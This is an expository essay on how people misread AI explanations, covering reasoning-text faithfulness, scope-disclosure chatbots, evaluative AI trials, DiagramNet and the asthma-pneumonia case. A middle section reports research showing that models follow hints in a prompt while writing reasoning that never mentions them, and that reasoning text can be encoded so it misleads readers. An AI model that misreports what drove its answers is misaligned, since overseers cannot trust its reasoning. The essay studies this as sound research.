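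Each probability is an estimate from having the model finish the text 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, two steps look much alike to a reader, but only the later one changed the probability. In the first, the model suggested checking the problem setup for an error. In the later one, it suggested that the error was in the coordinates of one point, which exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

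Filler would usually score close to zero on this measure, but so would nearly everything in the text about James, because the model would reach the answer, 540, from almost any point. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can score zero if the model would reliably have written something equivalent. Testing readers this way will require harder problems.

Researchers could also change a step instead of deleting it. For example, they could replace the 16 students with 15 and see whether the model then takes a quarter of 15. People who understand how the model is using the text should be able to predict whether it will use the wrong number.

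Du and colleagues tested language models, rather than people, as readers. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points, which only about 2 per cent of steps in their main test set did. Noise in the measurements limited how well a reader could score at finding these steps, and the best model without special training reached about a ninth of that limit. Training raised scores to about half of the limit when the text ended in a wrong answer, but to only 10 to 20 per cent of it when the answer was right. This suggests that the words often don't reveal which steps mattered, although people might notice things that these models missed.

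People can do well when they only have to check an argument. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The participants often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But when the researchers inserted a mistake into plain step-by-step text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5 per cent of the time. This figure comes from fewer than 50 responses, because each person checked only one plain text and some of the texts contained no mistake.

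These results are compatible because the tasks require different knowledge. A reader only has to understand the problem to see that a calculation is wrong, but has to know something about the model to tell whether the calculation affected the answer.

### Misreported reasons and misread text

Reasoning text can lead to false beliefs about a model in two ways. The text may be wrong about what drove the answer, for example if a model follows a hint in the prompt but writes an argument that never mentions the hint. Even a perfect reader would then be misled. The text may also have driven the answer in a way the reader misunderstands, and only this second case is a misreading of something accurate.

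*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains how written reasoning can help a language model even when people misread it. The paper describes someone who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory resets every ten seconds. Each time, they can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever they needed to continue, perhaps in a private code, and leave out most of the calculations in between. Another person might misread the board even though everything on it was helping the writer. A language model is in a similar position because the text is all it carries forward from one word to the next.

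They also give a numerical example, a program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It calculates each number after the first from all the earlier ones:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

The program needs every number in the list, but the list doesn't show the formula. A program could also add 10 to each number before writing it down and subtract 10 before using it again. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would work just as well, but anyone who took the numbers at face value would misunderstand all of them.

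This shows that a text can lead a model to an answer without meaning what it appears to mean, but it doesn't show how often language models write such texts. Because language models learn from human writing, the ordinary meaning of a sentence like "That leaves 16 students" is still a sensible first guess about how a model will use it.

Du and colleagues cite more evidence that models misreport their reasons. In experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), models frequently followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning text. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. However, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs that text to perform well.

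Du and colleagues tested a small Qwen3 model on 100 stories about whether someone had behaved badly, adding a hint that favoured the less popular verdict. The hint raised the model's agreement with that verdict from 37 to 95 per cent, and lowered the share of reasoning texts with at least one consequential step from 58 to 15 per cent. The hint seems to have nearly fixed the verdict before the reasoning began. But this doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect, because the model wrote new reasoning each time the researchers reran it. The verdict may have depended on the model writing some argument for it, even if no particular argument was necessary.

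Readers may also fail to notice when a text leaves out part of an argument. In an experiment described in *C2-Faith* (2026), researchers removed some of the middle steps from texts and had three language models judge them. All three models overrated how complete the texts were.

### Predicting the next answer

An explanation that is wrong about some things may still help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, prefer to test explanations this way, partly because newer models are less likely to fall for hints. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two facts. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculate

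gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 30 per cent, because it removes 30 per cent of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The average gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on which model wrote the explanations. They reached the same conclusion when they used the models' reasoning text instead of explanations written for users.

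Most of this gain remained when the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Across the five families they compared, other models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. A good argument for an answer therefore seems to help with prediction whichever model writes it. The advantage of a model's own explanations is small but consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

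For 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, though anyone relying on that principle would have expected it to let the car continue.

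The evidence from people is much weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some of this increase may have come from considering each question twice.

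Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 then applied to the next question. They could mislead people when they included a persuasive detail that did not affect GPT-4's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. As with charts, readers assume that a detail is there because the model relies on it.

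Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and the models' accuracy improved far more than people's did, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. We therefore can't assume that the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' experiment would help people as much as they helped other models.

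### Whether the model is reasoning by abduction

A reader who imagines a thinker behind the text may also assume that the model reached its conclusion by comparing hypotheses. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models only appear to reason by abduction. A model learns from text which words are likely to come next. People's writing is full of explanations, so the likely continuation of a puzzle is often a plausible explanation of it. Asked why a lawn is wet, a model may write that it rained, but this doesn't mean it considered a sprinkler and ruled it out. On this view, models generate hypotheses but don't test them against the world unless someone connects them to other systems that can.

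This is a good reason not to infer from a plausible explanation that a model has compared it with others, but it is less convincing as an argument that models never compare or test hypotheses. Saying that a model predicts words doesn't tell us what it computes to predict them, just as saying that neurons fire doesn't tell us whether a person is reasoning. In Du and colleagues' geometry problem, the model proposed that it had misplaced a point, found the wrong sign, and became much more likely to reach the right answer. That is hard to distinguish from testing a hypothesis, at least about its own work. But the researchers could tell that this step mattered only by rerunning the model, because the earlier suggestion to check for an error had looked just as promising and made no difference.

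## What corrects a misreading

Missing information does not seem to be the only reason people misread an explanation. Xuan and colleagues tested this by giving the nine people they had interviewed about Alex's credit score a dashboard and then a chatbot. Both provided the information participants needed, but many of them kept their mistaken beliefs.

### A dashboard and a chatbot

The dashboard showed Alex's feature attribution, counterfactual explanation and ICE curves, which together had enough information to answer all four of the interviewers' questions. Participants answered the questions again and said which explanation they had used for each. They often settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for several questions, although they could have ranked the factors from the attribution and used the ICE curves to see what a change would do.

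Some participants took agreement between explanations as confirmation that they had read them correctly. One had ranked the factors by their ICE curves, which don't show importance. When the attribution appeared to match that ranking, the participant concluded that reading importance from the curves had been correct.

Agreement in one case is weak evidence that the steepest curve always belongs to the most important factor. Suppose the participant thinks it equally likely that this is true only 70 per cent of the time. A match raises the probability of "always" only from 50 to 59 per cent, because a match was likely either way. A single mismatch would have refuted "always", so looking for an applicant whose curves and bars disagreed would have been more useful.

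Another participant thought that Alex's number of loans had raised his score, because it was "at the peak of the curve" and the counterfactual didn't require him to increase it. The peak shows that any other number of loans would lower his score if his other five factors stayed the same. But an attribution also depends on how loans affect people whose other factors differ from his, so the attribution for his loans could still be negative. The counterfactual adds little evidence, since it can leave out factors that lowered his score.

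Participants could also ignore an explanation that didn't fit. One said about the attribution, "it doesn't make sense to me what the decrease and increase are for", and used only the ICE curves.

In the last stage, participants chose one explanation to examine further and put their own questions to a chatbot. A language model identified the topic of each question and ran a suitable explanation method on the scoring model. For example, someone who asked which factors mattered most would get a feature attribution. One participant read about feature attributions but still believed that the factors in Alex's counterfactual were the important ones. Another asked why ICE curves couldn't rank the factors, but still preferred them because they showed the effects of changes as well as Alex's current position. The chatbot had given both participants the right explanation but hadn't told them what was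 wrong with how they used the old one.

These failures count against the idea that people misread explanations only because the explanations leave questions open, since the participants had the answers available. The failures fit the abductive account better, because someone who has made sense of one chart can use the next to support the same interpretation. But the participants had also just defended their answers aloud to an interviewer, and may have wanted to be consistent.

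### Refuting the mistake

Researchers who study learning have found something similar with misconceptions about science. People who are given the correct information often keep their old belief because they don't notice that the two conflict. A refutation text states the misconception, explains why it is wrong, and gives the correct account. For example, it might say that many people think summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the sun, point out that the Earth is farthest from the sun in July, and explain how the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Rich and colleagues, which found that people revise misconceptions more successfully when they read the refutation and the explanation together than when they are merely told that they are wrong.

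Xuan and colleagues redesigned their chatbot on this principle and called it the Explanation Navigator. It follows four steps when someone asks a question about the explanation on the screen:

1. Identify what the person wants to know.
2. Check whether the current explanation can answer that.
3. If it can't, explain why not. The researchers call this scope disclosure.
4. Show an explanation that can answer the question, and explain why it is suitable.

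Suppose someone looking at an ICE curve asks which factor mattered most. The chatbot explains that the curve can't show this because of how the method works, and then shows a feature attribution. The original curve stays on the screen so the person can compare the two.

The researchers wrote a description of each method's purpose, how it works and what people can't infer from it, including the mistakes they had seen in the interviews. The language model therefore doesn't have to work out each method's limits itself. Ordinary programs calculate the numbers and draw the charts.

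### A trial with 316 people

The researchers then tested the procedure online with 316 people. Each person saw either feature attributions or ICE curves, in one of three conditions. One group saw only the explanation, with a short note about what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third had the full Navigator.

Participants studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. The explanation was enough to answer four of these questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

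| Correct answers | Explanation only | With scope disclosure | With disclosure and a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions, feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions, ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answerable questions, feature attribution | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

All the improvements on unanswerable questions were statistically significant, including those from the second chatbot condition to the third. But even with the full procedure, people got more than a third of these questions wrong.

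With feature attributions, people also did better on the answerable questions. This suggests they hadn't just learned to say "cannot tell" more often, which should have lowered their accuracy on those questions. With ICE curves, the full procedure raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13.4 percentage points. The effect of disclosure alone on these questions is less clear, because the researchers describe a benefit but the overall scores they report for ICE curves imply a small fall.

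The comparison with the first group is not entirely fair, because people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study. Some of their improvement could have come from the extra time and practice. A better comparison group would have spent the same six minutes asking a chatbot about something else, such as how lenders use credit scores.

Participants may also have learned particular facts rather than how to notice gaps in an explanation. More than three quarters of their questions to the chatbots went beyond the explanation on the screen, and the test then covered the same kinds of question. Someone could have learned that ICE curves don't show importance without becoming more careful about other charts. That would still correct a misreading, but to find out whether people also became more careful in general, researchers would need to test them on a type of explanation the chatbots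 had never discussed.

A bigger omission is that no group received the suitable explanation without the disclosure. The trial therefore shows that adding a suitable explanation to the disclosure helps, but not whether the explanation would work as well on its own. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because the first chatbot had already failed in the interviews. But only nine people were interviewed, and they had committed to an answer before they used the chatbot. Disclosure might matter less for people who haven't yet committed to one.

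Disclosure helped people answer "cannot tell", and seeing a suitable explanation helped them further, even though they no longer had it during the test. If the only problem were that explanations leave questions open, disclosure should have been enough. The abductive account fits this result because someone who has seen a chart that does show importance has less reason to suppose that a steep curve is meant to show it. Over-generalisation would explain the improvement better if most of it had come from the questions about whether a finding held for other applicants.

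People who received only the disclosure also rated feature attributions as less detailed than people who saw only the explanation did, possibly because they now knew what information was missing but still didn't have it. Those who used the full procedure didn't have this complaint, and found their chatbot more useful.

### Helping people guess better

Scope disclosure discourages people from drawing conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, while Hoffman and colleagues would rather help people draw better ones. They argue that explaining is an activity, and that no statement or image is an explanation in itself. They want AI systems to come with tools for finding out when the system works well, when it fails and why, and for users to share what they discover. As an example of teaching people to investigate in this way, they describe a training program by Kees van Dongen and colleagues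 that encouraged people to list several hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each. Hoffman and colleagues don't report a trial of their own proposal.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, turns this idea into a proposal for decision support that he calls evaluative AI. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Most AI systems that explain their recommendations behave like Bluster, and Miller thinks they should be more like Prudence. When he asked the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence that Prudence would help them more, because Miller also cites experiments in which people least liked the designs that best protected them from following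 bad advice.

Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, changes what people are trying to explain. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and why the system produced that diagnosis. With evaluative AI, she starts from the patient's symptoms and considers several diseases, and the system gives her evidence about each. Miller recommends this for important, infrequent decisions when people have time to compare the options.

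This could prevent some misreadings by reducing the need to interpret the model. But the doctor can still misread the evidence, and the right disease may not be on her list.

### Trials of evaluative AI

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. They measured how strongly each fact about a house supported each price:

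weight of evidence = log(probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

For example, suppose 60 per cent of expensive houses are well built, but only 20 per cent of other houses are. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so good construction is evidence for a high price. If the logarithm were negative, good construction would be evidence against a high price.

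One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden. The third saw evidence about all three prices, also without the prediction.

| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
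| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw evidence about all three prices made slightly better judgements and took no longer. But the researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the model. The group that saw the prediction would get more answers right if the model were right more than about 76 per cent of the time, assuming that everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction chose the right price and that people would behave the same way with a more accurate model.

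The researchers also asked 95 other people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence about all three prices relied on it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices were about equally well supported. But everyone chose medium for one house whose price was high, because all the evidence supported a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age and education. People in the evaluative AI group could click to see evidence for and against a high income. Their average error score was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for people who saw only the model's estimate. Answering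 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that evaluative AI did harm.

One reason may be that only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. Participants with any kind of AI help also mentioned fewer of the individual's characteristics when describing how they decided. The evaluative AI group mentioned 1.6 on average, compared with 3.1 among people who worked alone. People in the evaluative AI group may have left some of the thinking to the system even though it gave them no answer.

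The two trials also used different kinds of evidence. Kornowicz used SHAP values, which can be large even for a fact that is no evidence about the world, as with the slow clock. Le and colleagues calculated weight of evidence for each fact separately, so how slow the clock is would get a weight of zero. But if two facts nearly always occur together, adding up their separate weights counts the same evidence twice.

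In the newest trial, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people want before they say yes. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether the words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others received various kinds of help based on answers from GPT-4 that were right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated two quantities:

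sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is how often someone says yes when the theme is there, and the false alarm rate is how often they say yes when it isn't. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, someone with a hit rate of 40 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent has a sensitivity of about 1.4 and a threshold of about 0.9. Someone with rates of 60 and 13 per cent is equally good at telling the cases apart, but has a threshold of about 0.4.

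All the groups were about equally accurate, but people who saw a recommendation had lower thresholds than people who worked alone. The difference was 0.19 without an explanation and 0.34 with one. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as those who worked alone, but they took 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29 for people who saw only a recommendation. The larger effect of explanations fits other experiments, in which people judged events more likely once they had an explanation for them.

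Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", but whether it is harmful depends on which mistakes matter more. People working alone had an estimated threshold of 1.16, where 0 is neutral, so they were already very reluctant to say yes. A lower threshold would be worrying in deciding whether to accuse a suspect, but it could be an improvement in screening for a treatable disease.

None of these three trials tested what people believed about the model, so they can't show whether evaluative AI prevents misreading. To support the abductive account, a trial would have to show that people draw fewer unsupported conclusions about a model when they see evidence about rival hypotheses. Better decisions about houses would not be enough, because people could make them while keeping the same false beliefs about the model.

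### Machines that compare hypotheses

Another option is to have the machine do the abduction. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022) point out in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference* that people who receive a set of attributions mostly have to decide for themselves which to accept. They argue that a machine could make this choice if its learning algorithms performed genuine abduction, which they think today's inductive methods don't.

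Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023), in *Diagrammatization*, built DiagramNet, a system that does something like this for heart murmurs. Doctors learn to associate heart conditions with how a murmur's loudness changes. In aortic stenosis, for example, the murmur gets louder and then quieter, while in mitral regurgitation it stays level. DiagramNet finds the murmur in a recording and adjusts the typical loudness shape for each of four conditions to fit it as closely as possible. It then compares the fits, and can show the doctor the rejected shapes as well as the chosen one.

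One heart recording shows why the best fit isn't always the best explanation. The shapes for mitral valve prolapse and mitral stenosis both fitted it well. But the shape for mitral stenosis has more adjustable parts, so it can match the other one, and a doctor who saw only the shapes could easily have chosen the wrong condition. The timing settled the matter, because the murmur occurred while the heart was contracting, whereas murmurs from mitral stenosis occur while it relaxes.

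DiagramNet was more accurate than the six other models the researchers tested, including ordinary neural networks that didn't use these shapes. The researchers also showed the explanations to seven medical students. When the explanations used murmur shapes, the students said they trusted the system in 12 of 14 cases, and one said of the shapes, "I can understand this without having to think". When the explanations were heatmaps of the parts of the recording that mattered to an ordinary network, the students said they trusted the system in 13 of 26 cases.

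That remark is worrying as well as encouraging, because the researchers used only cases that the AI had diagnosed correctly and so couldn't tell whether the students would have noticed a mistake. They also didn't compare students who formed their own hypotheses with students who received the AI's. They acknowledge that this comparison would have directly tested whether machine abduction helps.

DiagramNet's final diagnosis depends both on how well its shape fits and on an initial prediction from a more conventional neural network, so a doctor can still misread the system by assuming that the fit alone decided it. DiagramNet also considers only the conditions its designers gave it. For a patient with any other condition, it has to choose from a "bad lot", a set of hypotheses that doesn't include the true one. Lim and colleagues say that generating new hypotheses remains an open research problem.

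### Asthma and pneumonia

People sometimes do this step very well. The computer scientist Rich Caruana helped build models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, to help hospitals decide whom to admit. The most accurate model was a neural network, which was hard to interpret. As he recounts in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk, a simpler model trained on the same data produced the unexpected rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

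When the researchers asked doctors about the rule, the doctors thought it probably reflected a real pattern in the data, but they didn't think asthma protected anyone. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so the hospital had probably admitted these patients straight away. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and that intensive treatment had brought their risk below that of other patients.

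Suppose, using invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 20 per cent of people with asthma if they go home, 5 per cent if they get intensive care, and 10 per cent of everyone else. If everyone with asthma gets intensive care, a model will correctly learn that they die half as often as other patients. If a hospital then sent them home because the model rated them low-risk, their risk of death would rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

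The doctors' reasoning follows Peirce's schema closely. The rule was surprising, but it would be a matter of course if people with asthma got better care. Someone who concluded that asthma protects the lungs would be using the same form of reasoning. The doctors did better because they knew how hospitals treat these patients, so they had a rival hypothesis that fitted both the rule and the rest of medicine. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants also had a plausible story, about widowed people inheriting assets, but used it to approve of a model without checking it.

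If the treatment hypothesis is right, other conditions that make doctors act quickly should also show the same pattern. Caruana (2022) lists two, a history of chest pain and a history of heart disease, that a later model also associated with lower risk. This is some support for the hypothesis, but it is not experimental evidence. A direct test would mean withholding care from people with asthma, and Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical.

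He thinks the same model can be good for one purpose and bad for another. A health insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care can use the asthma rule as it stands, but a hospital deciding whom to treat has to repair the model first. The rule was accurate, and a note about what it covers could have warned people not to treat it as medical advice. But they would still have needed the doctors' guess to explain why the pattern was there.

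### Asking the model

When a hypothesis is about the model itself, people can often test it by changing an input. Alex could enter one more loan, then one fewer, and see what happens to his score. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) recommends tools such as sliders for testing such ideas before reaching a conclusion, but reports no trial of them. The theorem about feature attributions does not apply to this kind of test, because the answer comes from the model's behaviour near Alex's own case rather than from a comparison with other people.

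The number of possible queries grows quickly as Alex changes more factors. If each of his six factors could take ten values, trying every change to a single factor would take 54 queries. Trying every change to two factors would take another 1,215, and there would be a million possible profiles in all. A hypothesis would help him choose which queries to try. He also needs a query that could prove him wrong. If he believes that more loans would help, he should try adding one to his own profile and to the profile of someone who pays late. Testing both profiles would also guard against over-generalising from himself.

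Letting people experiment with a model may not be enough to correct a misreading. Chromik and colleagues' participants could enter imaginary loan requests but still answered only about three of eight questions about the model correctly. If querying did remove most misreadings by itself, that would support the view that people mainly lacked the answers. If it worked only when people first wrote down two rival hypotheses, that would be better evidence for the abductive account. Nobody in these studies has compared querying with and without that step.

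Querying a model also can't show why it behaves as it does. Someone who changed a patient's input to the pneumonia model from "no asthma" to "asthma" would have seen the predicted risk fall, as the rule stated. However many patients they tried, they would have learned nothing about the care that patients with asthma had received.
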